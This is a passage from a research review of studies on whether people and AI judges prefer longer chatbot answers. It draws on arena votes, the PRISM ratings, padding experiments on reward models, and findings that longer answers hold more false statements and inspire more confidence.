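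Voters may also have had few very short answers to choose from. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to compare answers from models with and without web search. It judged that 83% of the search models' answers to lookups, and 72% of the other models' answers, gave extensive background or a preamble before addressing the question. If readers have to look for the fact in both answers, the shorter one saves them less effort than a one-line answer would. We cannot tell from these votes how a one-line answer would have done.

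A category can have a small positive weight on length even if voters prefer a length between the shortest and longest answers, because a single weight averages the pairs where extra length helps with those where it hurts. To find that preferred length, an analyst would have to estimate the weight separately for short and long answers within the category, or add a squared term for length.

### Could something else explain the gap?

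The two estimates may use different units of length. If Miroyan and colleagues normalised d separately within each category, one unit for lookups would be one standard deviation among lookups only. The gap would then disappear if relative lengths varied less than half as much on lookups as they did overall. That seems unlikely, because an answer to a factual question can be one sentence or several paragraphs.

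A more serious possibility is that the gap arises because answers to lookups were shorter to begin with. They averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for analysis and 423 for creative generation. If voters gave each extra word the same credit on every kind of question, the weight on d would be about 2.3 times as large for analysis as for lookups, because d measures proportions and doubling the length of a typical answer adds that many more words for analysis. The observed ratio between the full set and lookups is 2.14. A fixed credit per word could therefore produce most of the gap even if voters ignored the type of question.

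Voters may not credit words at a fixed rate. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a platform run by the French government, and measured length differences in tokens rather than proportions. After they allowed for the models' identities, formatting and several features of the language, one standard deviation of extra length went with 8.3% higher odds of winning. The figure was 44.6% among shorter answers and 6.3% among longer ones. Measured by the weight γ, the logarithm of the odds ratio, extra tokens counted about six times as much among shorter answers.

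Compar:IA's voters were far from giving a fixed credit per word, since an extra token counted six times as much among shorter answers as among longer ones. A quarter of the answers had fewer than 380 tokens and a quarter had more than 1,138, so a typical answer in the longer half was about three times as long as one in the shorter half. Even a proportional increase, such as doubling the answer, therefore counted roughly twice as much among shorter answers. If Search Arena's voters behaved in the same way, the short answers to lookups should have produced a larger length weight than other answers, but they produced a smaller one.

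The shorter half of Compar:IA probably includes failures such as refusals, which are short and tend to lose, and this would make the effect of length steeper in that half.

The comparison still makes the short-answers explanation less likely. The Search Arena votes are public, so an analyst could test that explanation directly by fitting both measures of length to the same votes.

Stronger models may also write more. In Search Arena the higher-scoring models did, and LMArena found that the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that shared first place wrote nearly twice as much as most of its rivals. The regression adjusts for this by estimating a separate strength for each model. If Gemini always wrote twice as much and always won, its strength estimate could account for the wins. The length weight comes mainly from whether a model does better when it writes more than usual relative to its rival. This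 adjustment can be large. On Compar:IA, the extra odds associated with bold text fell from 29.1% to 11.0% after Zilinskas and colleagues included the models' identities and the other features.

A single strength estimate for each model can't account for differences in quality among that model's answers. A model will usually write a longer and better answer when it finds four good sources than when it finds one. *JudgmentBench* (2026) contains an extreme case, with answers written to different levels of quality. The longer answer was the better one in 99.3% of the pairs, and human judges chose the better one 66.9% of the time. No regression on such pairs could determine how much of that 66.9% was due to length.

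If length only misled voters, controlling for it should bring a ranking closer to independent measures of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared rankings of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure based on benchmark results. The rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking and 0.635 after they controlled for length, formatting and language together. This is weak evidence that the controls removed some real differences in quality, because the sample is small and they didn't control for length alone.

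Voters may also skim the answers. Miroyan and colleagues checked whether each cited page in roughly 800 conversations supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27. Voters who opened the links would not have rewarded the two almost equally. Longer answers have room for more citations of both kinds, so length may explain part of this result, but it still suggests that voters often reward signs of thoroughness without checking them. If they did so on lookups, the weight of 0.156 overstates how much extra text helped the people who asked.

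### When one answer is much longer

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a chat platform that occasionally shows users a second answer beside the usual one during ordinary conversations. The user picks the better answer, or marks both as good or both as bad, and continues from the winner. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows that when the answers differed by 2,000 tokens, the longer one won 67% of the time and the shorter one 20%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, the longer answer won about 77% of the time.

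These are raw win rates, not adjusted for which models wrote the answers. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers on the platform, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st place to 4th when Scale AI controlled for length. Users also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate the wait with more careful thought, but longer answers also generally take longer to load.

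Pairs of answers that differ by 2,000 tokens are also weak evidence about factual lookups. One answer in each pair must be longer than 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, and few models write that much in reply to a question like "What is the capital of France?" The 20% and 67% figures must therefore come mostly from requests for code, long documents and detailed explanations, where a much shorter answer may well be incomplete.

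Scale AI's prompt categories would suit a better test because they nearly match the distinction Bu and colleagues have in mind. They include "Closed QA", for factual questions answered in a word or phrase, and "Open QA", for questions that need a longer response. Scale AI's report gives the share of prompts of each type but no effect of length by type, and the company's policy is not to share the votes behind its rankings with outsiders.

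*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. Paid workers, many from rural and marginalised communities, read pairs of answers on a smartphone and explained their choices aloud. Three workers judged each of the 21,690 pairs. The workers slightly preferred the longer answer, and this preference grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference passed 100 words.

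This looks like what would happen if answers had an ideal length and the longer answer exceeded it. Watts and colleagues have another explanation. They limited answers to 300 words and suspect that many of the longest contained gibberish, because the models were not very good at these languages. Their data could show which explanation is right, since workers on the same project also rated every answer individually and marked any that were gibberish. If the advantage of longer answers still weakened past 100 words after an analyst removed the marked answers, the ideal length explanation would be much more plausible.

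PARIKSHA also has only 20 questions per language, on health, finance and local culture. The published examples, such as how to improve one's posture or how a debit card differs from a credit card, are mostly requests for an explanation. Watts and colleagues report how well judges agreed on cultural and other questions, but do not report the effect of length separately for each type of question.

The results from the three platforms are fairly consistent if extra length helps less as answers get longer. Compar:IA's voters still slightly favoured the longer answer when both were long, and SEAL Showdown's voters still favoured it when the gap in length was very large. Only PARIKSHA's results hint that more text eventually hurts, and garbled text could explain them. *JudgmentBench* raises another possibility, that judges respond more to which answer is longer than to how much longer it is. The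 advantage would then level off at large gaps even if there were no ideal length.

### Other preferences that change with the request

Search Arena provides the clearest estimate of how the weight on length differs by type of request. Other analyses show that preferences for formatting also vary by type. Zilinskas and colleagues used French keywords to sort Compar:IA's prompts into ten types of task. An extra standard deviation of code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% on coding requests and lowered them by 6.1% on writing requests. Bold text was associated with 26.7% higher odds on explanations and 38.9% higher odds on advice. The estimate for translations was negative but not distinguishable from zero. The study did not estimate the effect of length by task. The keyword sorting is crude, and it put about a third of prompts in "other".

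*VibeCheck* (2024) found a similar difference in Chatbot Arena votes comparing Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. It analysed science and coding prompts separately from writing prompts, and found that logical rigour had little effect on which answer people preferred for writing.

Over all prompts, code blocks raised the odds of winning by a negligible 0.8%, because they helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Length could have similarly mixed effects within the lookup category. "When was the Mona Lisa painted?" and a question about a company's latest results are both lookups, but a reader might want one line for the first and several paragraphs for the second. If so, the weight of 0.156 could be the average of a negative weight on the simplest questions and a larger positive one on the rest.

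Besides the Search Arena votes, LMArena has published a dataset of about 140,000 votes from its platform. *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind its current rankings, can include length as a feature. An analyst could use these to fit one length weight to questions with a one-line answer and another to the remaining lookups, and so test whether the preferred length differs between them.

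## What people say they want, and how people differ

A vote between two answers shows which one someone preferred, but not how long an answer they would have asked for. Researchers can ask about length directly in a survey, but respondents then have no answers to judge. Some researchers have therefore compared what people say they want with how they rate real answers. Those ratings also help to show how much the preferred length depends on the question and how much on the person.

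### Concise or detailed?

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions*, surveyed 411 people, nearly all of them chatbot users, when such services were still new. They asked whether "the system's response needs to be [concise] or [detailed]" for each of seven purposes, including getting advice, retrieving information, leisure and solving specialised problems. Fewer than 40% wanted detailed answers for leisure, such as film recommendations and games, both among the 297 people who answered in Chinese and among the 114 who answered in English.

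Wang and colleagues single out only leisure when discussing length. On a companion question, about whether answers should be factual or creative, they name four purposes for which fewer than 40% chose "factual". If they were equally thorough about length, at least 40% of one language group wanted detail for every purpose except leisure, including information retrieval, which the survey described as "fast and direct access to factual information".

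The survey question offered no middle option between concise and detailed, though an answer can be both. It also gave no sample answers, so someone who considers 50 words concise and someone who considers 300 words concise could tick the same box. Respondents could not skip purposes for which they had never used a chatbot, and leisure use was uncommon. The survey supports the general claim that people expect different kinds of answers for different purposes, but it is little help in deciding how long those answers should be.

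The sample was also unusual. Wang and colleagues shared the survey mainly through graduate students' and professors' social media, and between 40% and 50% of respondents used a chatbot daily. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited a broader sample of 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023, and only 7% used one daily.

Before talking to any model, each PRISM participant wrote a short description of how an AI should behave. In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, showed 530 of them their descriptions, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. By then, the share of this group who used a chatbot daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%.

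Kirk and colleagues used a language model to split the descriptions into separate wishes and grouped these into 20 topics. One topic combined detailed explanations with easy ones, and another covered writing style, including being concise. Only personalised guidance became significantly more common, so there was no detectable shift towards brevity after two years of heavier use. A modest shift could have gone unnoticed because the writing-style topic also covered formality and grammar. People may also tend to agree with their own words when they see them again.

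*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* doesn't fill the gap, because its designers assume that people prefer brevity on their test prompts.

### Ratings of answers to the same prompt

PRISM's conversations show what the same people reward. A participant typed an opening message, up to four of 21 language models answered it, and the participant placed each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, re-analysed 29,347 of these ratings, given by 1,396 participants in 7,978 conversations. They fitted a model of this form:

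rating = conversation + w × length + other features + model + position + error

The conversation term is a separate constant for each conversation. It accounts for everything the answers to one prompt share, such as how difficult the question is and how generously the person rates. The length weight w therefore comes only from comparing answers that one person read in reply to the same prompt. The model term accounts for some language models being better than others, much as the strengths do in the analysis of arena votes. Chen and colleagues measured length as the logarithm of the word count, so doubling an answer's length has the same effect whatever its starting length.

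An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher (standard error 0.31). Length had the largest weight of the 12 features, followed by how well the answer matched the prompt in meaning, at 3.69. For comparison, the best and worst rated answers in a conversation typically differed by 52 points.

As with the arena votes, some of the 5.56 points could still reflect differences in quality among one model's answers. In later turns, participants compared two answers from the same model, and the length weight was 1.84. But the original PRISM study found that ratings of these pairs were closer together, which would shrink any weight, so the drop doesn't show how much of the 5.56 came from differences between models.

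These were all short answers by 2023 models. Kirk and colleagues had told the models to use no more than 50 words, partly to stop length from confounding the ratings, and the median answer was 57 words. That length falls between the sentence and the paragraph in Kaisser and colleagues' search experiment. Lin and colleagues' students mostly preferred the paragraph even for simple facts, so one would expect a positive length weight in this range for almost any question.

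In a 2025 follow-up experiment, Kirk and colleagues had participants choose among opening answers from four models. The answers covered much the same range of lengths as before, with model averages from 262 to 355 characters, or roughly 45 to 60 words. Each extra 100 characters (about 17 words) multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57, so an answer 100 characters longer than an otherwise equal one would be chosen over it 61% of the time.

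That rate cannot hold as answers get much longer. If it held up to 400 words, a 400-word answer would beat one of about 65 words more than 99.9% of the time. Scale AI's users chose the longer answer in only about 77% of decided contests when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The PRISM weights probably reflect how much people dislike answers that are too short, and may not apply to answers of several hundred words.

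### Longer prompts and controversial topics

Chen and colleagues also let the length weight vary with the context. Participants were meant to hold two unguided conversations on any subject, two on something connected with their values, and two on something controversial. The length weight was 0.96 points higher in conversations about values than in unguided ones, and 1.68 points higher in controversial ones. It also rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length.

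The table shows the weights that these differences imply, assuming that the three types of conversation average out to the overall figure of 5.56 and that prompt length has the same effect in each.

| Type of conversation | Short prompt (one SD below average) | Average prompt | Long prompt (one SD above average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 3.4 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| About values | 4.3 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
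| Controversial | 5.1 | 6.4 | 7.8 |

On these figures, people reward length more than twice as much after a long prompt on a controversial topic as after a short unguided one. Chen and colleagues added this analysis after writing their plan, so it is exploratory. But the effect of prompt length is nearly eight times its standard error and the effect of controversy about four times, so both are hard to dismiss as chance.

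Every weight in the table is positive, as the varying weight hypothesis predicts. The ideal length hypothesis explains this equally well if nearly all the answers were too short, since a 57-word answer would be furthest below the ideal on the prompts that call for the longest answers.

The analysis also doesn't separate factual questions from open ones, which is the distinction that matters most for Bu and colleagues' claim. An unguided conversation could begin with a request for a capital city or for a poem. The three types differ mainly in how subjective they are, and people have a reason to want longer answers on subjective topics. Chen and colleagues found that participants perceived longer answers as summarising more viewpoints, which matters more for abortion than for the boiling point of ethanol.

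Prompt length is a poor substitute for question type. Short prompts probably include many factual lookups, but "Explain quantum physics" has only three words. Sorting by prompt length would put Bu and colleagues' examples in the wrong order, because "Explain to me like I'm five" has six words and the garlic question has eight. The smaller weight on length for lookups in Search Arena is more direct evidence about question type.

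### What people ask for and what they reward

After each conversation, PRISM participants wrote a few lines about what would have made it better. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to pick out comments that asked for shorter answers ("too wordy") or longer ones ("not detailed enough"). Using these rules, they found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%. This difference is unsurprising because the answers were so short.

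The rules missed most such requests. An independent coder read 222 of the comments and judged about three quarters of the flagged requests genuine. The rules caught only 22% of the requests for shorter answers and 18% of those for longer ones, though both figures are uncertain (the first could be anywhere from 12% to 56%). They tended to miss indirect requests, such as a wish for more examples. Dividing the share of flags that were genuine by the share of requests caught suggests that comments with such requests were about four times as common as the rules indicated.

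Even so, the requests predicted how people rated. For each conversation, Chen and colleagues took the participant's other conversations and subtracted the share with a request for longer answers from the share with a request for shorter ones. The length weight fell by 6.16 points as this score went from 0 to 1. Someone who had asked for a shorter answer in one of five other conversations would have a length weight about 1.2 points lower than someone who had made no requests about length.

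By the same calculation, a person who had asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would have a length weight close to zero, meaning they would have no clear preference for shorter or longer answers. Very few participants came near this extreme, so the estimate depends on extending a straight line well past most of the data.

The association remained when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations, so it does not depend on people explaining ratings they had already given. A request did not predict the length weight in the same conversation, but that estimate (−0.39 points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 either way) is too imprecise to show that people's comments are unrelated to the ratings they have just given. Its range includes −1.2, the difference associated with a single request in one of five other conversations.

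Participants' answers to the opening survey were less informative. The survey asked how important it was for an AI to be factual and informative, well written, helpful, safe, creative, open to several viewpoints and in line with the participant's values. How a person ranked these seven qualities did not detectably predict the length weight (p = 0.17). People who gave "factual and informative" a high priority did not reward length more, even though participants generally perceived longer answers as more factual and informative.

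The survey had no question about length, so this does not show that people are unaware of their own preferences about it. People who wanted brevity could not say so in the survey, but they could write "too long" in a comment. The comparison shows that general priorities are a poor guide to a specific preference, but it does not show how well a direct question about length would work. Chen and colleagues consider such questions promising. People would probably welcome them too, since PRISM-X participants were more comfortable with personalisation based on what they had stated or rated than with personalisation inferred from their behaviour.

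The opening survey did predict the length weight when Chen and colleagues used the importance ratings themselves instead of the rankings (p = 0.006). People who cared more about an AI reflecting their values rewarded length less, by 0.78 points per standard deviation. The requests about length had an effect of the same size. Chen and colleagues had not anticipated the result for values and don't explain it, so it needs repeating on other data before anyone relies on it.

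### How much depends on the person

If requests in one conversation predict ratings in another, some of the taste for length must belong to the person. Chen and colleagues estimated how much by treating the length weight of person i in conversation c as a sum of three parts:

w(i, c) = 0.23 + a(i) + b(i, c)

The weight is now measured in standard deviations of each person's own ratings, so that someone who uses the whole slider doesn't appear to care more about length than someone who stays near the middle. The average weight is 0.23. The term a(i) raises or lowers the weight in all of a person's conversations, while b(i, c) changes it in only one. If a person's weights in different conversations are more like one another than like other people's, then a varies between people. If they differ from one another by more than noise in the ratings would produce, then b varies between conversations.

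For length, a and b both had a standard deviation of 0.17, nearly three quarters of the average weight. The evidence for stable differences between people was stronger for length than for any other feature. The test statistic was 103, compared with a maximum of 7.8 in simulations without such differences. The estimate barely changed when Chen and colleagues allowed for prompt length and type of conversation, so a habit of writing long prompts does not explain the differences.

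These estimates offer some support for a change of sign in the length weight. If a and b follow normal distributions, as this kind of model assumes, the weight is negative on average for about 9% of people and negative in about 17% of conversations. In those conversations, people would prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers even when both were around 57 words long. The percentages depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions, because a skewed distribution could have the same spread without going below zero. Chen and colleagues don't report how many people actually preferred shorter answers.

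The variation between conversations, captured by the term b, comes partly from the question and partly from the person's mood, what they already knew, and anything peculiar to the answers they saw. Chen and colleagues measured two aspects of context, prompt length and type of conversation. Judging by the size of their effects, these two would account for only about a seventh of the variance in b. Some of the rest may come from the difference between factual and open questions, but nobody has tested that on these data. A reward model that takes only the prompt as input could learn the part of b that comes from the question, but it could not learn a.

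The evidence for stable personal differences depends on the statistical model. A second method, which made fewer assumptions, gave a range for the variance of *a* that included zero. It was much less precise, so its result neither confirms nor contradicts the first.

### Why knowing the person barely improves prediction

Despite large personal differences, people's comments about length and formatting only slightly improved predictions of which answers they preferred. Chen and colleagues predicted which of two answers a person had rated higher in conversations not used to train the model. A model that treated everyone alike was right for 65.8% of pairs. Adding people's comments from their other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more pair in 770. The 95% interval was 0.02 to 0.24 points, not corrected for the dozen comparisons they made.

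Other kinds of personal information did no better. Using weights estimated from a person's own ratings lowered accuracy by 0.02 points, and using demographic details and experience with AI lowered it by 0.55 points. A more flexible model that still treated everyone alike raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

The main obstacle is that each person gave few ratings. Participants held a median of six conversations and rated about four answers in each. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights twice, from two random halves of their conversations, and the two sets of estimates were almost uncorrelated (0.02 on average across the features). When they simulated participants whose taste for length differed as much as the model had estimated, the correlation for length was still only 0.04.

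A correlation of 0.04 means that the error in such an estimate is between four and five times as large as the real differences between people. By the usual formula relating reliability to the amount of data, a person would have to rate four answers in each of about 60 conversations for half of the variation in these estimates to reflect real differences. A regular chatbot user has that many conversations within months, but hardly anyone rates that many answers in each.

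Comments about length need less data, but they are rare. At least 69% of participants had no detected request about length, so the comments added nothing for most people. Even a correct personal length weight changes a prediction only when the two answers differ in length and are otherwise close.

Human judgments are also noisy. In the PRISM-X experiment, participants rated and ranked the same four conversations, doing one task right after the other, and their top-rated and top-ranked models matched in only 68.8% of trials. More information about a person can't help predict the part of their choice that would change if they chose again a minute later.

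Kirk and colleagues found a similarly small gain from individual tuning when they trained language models on the PRISM ratings. One model learned from everyone's ratings together, and another also learned a setting for each participant. Two years later, the participants returned and compared opening answers without knowing which model was which. They chose the individually tuned model in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model in 28.5%, and the original, untuned model in 22.0%. The difference between the first two was at the edge of statistical significance.

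A fourth model, given a written description of the participant in its instructions, did worst, at 17.7%. Its answers were also the shortest, averaging 262 characters against 306 for the untuned model. If each extra 100 characters multiplies the odds of being chosen by 1.57, that gap alone would reduce the model's odds to 0.82 times those of the untuned model. The measured figure was 0.80. Kirk and colleagues found that most of the penalty disappeared once they controlled for length. An experiment on personalisation can therefore end up measuring the effect of length if nobody checks how much each model writes.

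The individually tuned model kept a significant advantage over the untuned model after the same adjustment for length, while the pooled model lost more of its lead. Kirk and colleagues also point out that a model trained on everyone's choices can learn what people tend to want for a given kind of prompt without knowing who wrote it, because people's preferences are partly correlated with what they ask.

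## Tests that separate added information from added words

The votes and ratings behind these length weights came from answers that differed in content as well as length, so they don't show whether people preferred the length or the information. This matters for reward models because a bonus for length also rewards padding, and the bonus is unnecessary if the model already rewards useful information. An experiment that separates the two has to add words without adding information, which Kaisser and colleagues' nested passages did not do.

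### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues proposed a way of dividing the preference for longer answers into parts. They start from the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer. The judge picks the answer of higher quality, and they assume that

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge would accept the answer, given the prompt. It reflects qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, given the prompt, and longer answers usually have more of it. Hu and colleagues measured information mass with conditional entropy, which rises as a text adds varied material but not when it only repeats itself.

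They tested the formula on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a standard test of chat models. GPT-4 answered each instruction in several styles, and the same version of GPT-4 then compared these answers with its ordinary ones. An answer of equal quality should win half the time.

Pasting an ordinary answer three times tripled its length without changing its information mass, and these answers won less than half the time. Answers that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated details also did worse than ordinary ones. GPT-4's brief answers, which kept to the most crucial points, won 16.0% of comparisons, while its comprehensive answers won 65.8%. GPT-4, which also judged the comparisons, therefore favored longer answers when they covered more, but not when the extra length came from repetition or unrelated details. Exact repetition is easy to spot, but ordinary padding restates a point in new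 words, which a judge can mistake for new material.

Entropy also does not distinguish information the asker wanted from information about something else. The answers full of unrelated details had about the same entropy as the ordinary answers. Hu and colleagues count relevance as part of desirability. Two facts can add the same information mass to an answer, but which of them improves it depends on the question.

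In a further test, GPT-4 answered the same instructions at five lengths. The ordinary answers that served as the reference averaged 364 words.

| Length requested (words) | Average length | Entropy per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

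Each increase in length added less entropy than the one before, and the last one lowered the win rate. GPT-4 as a judge seems to prefer answers of roughly 700 words, averaged over all the instructions. The drop could be due to chance, since it is only about 1.8 standard errors if the two sets count as independent samples. Hu and colleagues attribute it to a loss of desirability, such as poorer consistency, in very long answers. That is plausible, but they define desirability as independent of length, which conflicts with this explanation.

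Most of these verdicts came from GPT-4. For the concise and detailed answers, Hu and colleagues also asked 25 people who work in the tech industry and know language models well. These judges chose the concise answers 10.8% of the time and the detailed ones 61.6%, so the preference for fuller answers isn't limited to language models. But Hu and colleagues report no human verdicts on the tripled answers or the ones with unrelated details, which best separate added words from added information.

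Hu and colleagues describe one case in which people and GPT-4 disagreed. The task was to decide whether a tweet calling someone an idiot was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while the human judges preferred a much shorter one. Hu and colleagues say the question was too simple to warrant such a long answer. They chose this example to illustrate their point, so it proves little, but one would expect extra text to count against an answer to this kind of question.

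AdapAlpaca was designed to compare models fairly by setting each answer against a reference from the same 200-word band of length. With human judges, this raised the win rate of the concise answers from 10.8% to 29.6% and lowered that of the detailed ones from 61.6% to 56.0%. Both rates moved about halfway to 50%. This change can't be attributed to length alone, because matching answers by length also tends to match the amount of information they contain. The bands are also wide enough to leave large differences in length. References in the shortest band averaged 146 words, so a 50-word answer would still be compared with one about three times as long.

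AdapAlpaca is more useful for checking what a model gains from training on preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In the largest model Hu and colleagues tested, DPO lengthened the average answer from 184 to 267 words. With GPT-4 as the judge, it raised the win rate by 8.3 points against the ordinary references and by 7.0 points against references of matching length, so most of the gain did not depend on the references being shorter.

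Hu and colleagues also scored the concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten widely used reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. Hu and colleagues present this as length bias, but it could equally be a preference for information, since the detailed answers were longer and also contained more information.

### Padding that keeps the facts

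Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested subtler padding on five language models acting as judges. In each of 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3-70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24, so these three favoured the padding. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. Claude chose the shorter version only six more times than the longer one, which is weak evidence that it prefers brevity. One of the paper's summary claims, that all five judges preferred the shorter version, contradicts these figures.

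In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer in at least 88% of these pairs. A judge that always chose the longer answer would have scored 100%, so the result is most informative for GPT-4o and Claude, which had not preferred padded answers. These two seem to respond to completeness rather than length. However, the truncation was mechanical, and an answer that stops abruptly is easy to reject.

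Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closest to running such a test on human readers. They took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena and had a language model make an answer to each one wordier, keeping other features as constant as possible. The model then rewrote the answer again in a plainer form, so that both versions would share any habits of the rewriting model. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted.

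The reward models and language-model judges in the study favored the wordier answer 60.1% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features, including length, jargon and flattery, and the language-model judges disagreed most with the human majority on length and one other feature. A model's preference for wordy answers is therefore poor evidence that people prefer them too.

The study's own example shows how hard it is to lengthen an answer without adding information. The plain answer to a question about the benefits of exercise mentions cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and less stress in ten words. The wordy version has 41 words and uses phrases like "muscular fortification", but it also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions resistance training and cortisol. Readers might choose it for the practical advice or reject it for the style.

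### One correct solution at two lengths

Researchers can lengthen a math solution and still check whether it reaches the right answer. *One Bias After Another* used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation and context, which raised the average to 477 words. Five reward models scored the solutions. Accuracy in the table is the share of problems on which the correct solution scored higher than the incorrect one.

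| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa, an older model, did no better than guessing when the two solutions were similar in length. It usually picked the correct solution when that solution was much longer, so it was very probably responding to length rather than the mathematics.

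The four newer models made the opposite mistake. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose answers, and *One Bias After Another* concludes that such efforts can overcorrect. AllenAI's model did not do much better than guessing when the correct solution was the verbose one. Part of the drop may be justified, since a good reward model should lower the score if the small model introduced mistakes into the working while nearly tripling its length.

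The study aims for a reward that does not change with length when correctness is the same. The accuracy figures test a weaker condition, because they compare each correct solution with the incorrect one but never the two correct solutions with each other. A reward model could score the 477-word solution somewhat below the 171-word one, as many readers of a simple arithmetic problem would, and still do well. It fails only when the length penalty is large enough that the incorrect solution scores higher. The test therefore sets a minimum standard without requiring a decision about how long a solution should be.

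The newer models do not always penalise length. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark with varied prompts, their scores rose with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. These correlations pool answers to different prompts, so they may partly reflect prompts that attract both long answers and high scores. When the researchers compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward had an average magnitude of only 0.10 across the five models on AlpacaEval prompts, and 0.08 on GSM8K. A reward model can therefore misjudge a heavily expanded answer even if its scores are almost unrelated to ordinary differences in length.

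### What longer answers cost

Extra information can also be false. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. They split each biography into single factual statements and checked these automatically against Wikipedia, then against Google results if that failed. The share of supported statements, or factual precision, was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as a virus, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

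For biographies, even a small percentage fall in precision means disproportionately more false statements in a longer text. If every hundred words contain the same number of statements, a 500-word biography has about 4.8 times as many true statements as a 100-word one, and about 8.6 times as many false ones. Precision also falls early, from 97.1% in the first sentence to 92.0% in the second, and averages 90.8% over everything after the first. If answers to factual lookups follow the same pattern, an answer that opens with the fact becomes less reliable from its second sentence.

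Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations. They found that early errors did not spread. When they falsified the first sentence of a biography, for instance by changing a birth date, the rest was about as accurate as before. A longer preceding text did not make a section of fixed length less accurate either. Accuracy depended instead on how much the model had to write on one topic. When it wrote 400 words on a person's early life and another 400 on their personal life, 82.5% of the statements had support. When it divided each 400-word answer between the two topics, 85.4% did. They conclude that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably and begins to add doubtful ones.

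If that is right, how much length hurts accuracy also depends on the question, because a model should run out of reliable facts sooner on a narrow question than on a broad one. The automatic checker may exaggerate the effect. It agreed with human fact-checkers on 89% of statements, and the obscure details in long answers may be harder to confirm even when they are true. The experiments also used only the August 2024 version of one model.

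Longer answers can also seem more trustworthy. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question was correct. The model's answer to each question stayed the same, but its explanation varied. Some people saw only a statement, about nine words long, of how sure the model was. Others saw a short explanation (typically 24 to 34 words) or a long one (typically 64 to 115).

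People were more confident in the answer after a short explanation than after none, and more confident still after a long one. The Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data support an effect over no effect, were over 100 for the first difference and 25 for the second. Steyvers and colleagues count anything above 10 as strong evidence. The explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, people rated the right answer as more likely to be correct 57% of the time with no explanations and 54% with long ones, where guessing would give 50%.

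The long explanations gave reasons and definitions, but this information was no use for judging whether the answer was right. Lin and colleagues' students could check an answer against an encyclopedia, but a chatbot's explanation comes from the same model as its answer and can share its errors. Some of the positive length weight on lookups in Search Arena may therefore come from voters who felt reassured by a longer answer. This is a guess, because Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence, not choice.

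### When a short answer is complete

These findings suggest a reason the preferred length would depend on the question. Once an answer has given the boiling point of ethanol, more text can only repeat it or go beyond what the person asked, though some readers may still want the background. An answer about how vaccines work has no such clear endpoint, so more text can add to what the person asked for until the relevant or reliable facts run out. If this explanation is right, the ideal length depends on how much there is to say in answer to the question, and people need not prefer length for its own sake.

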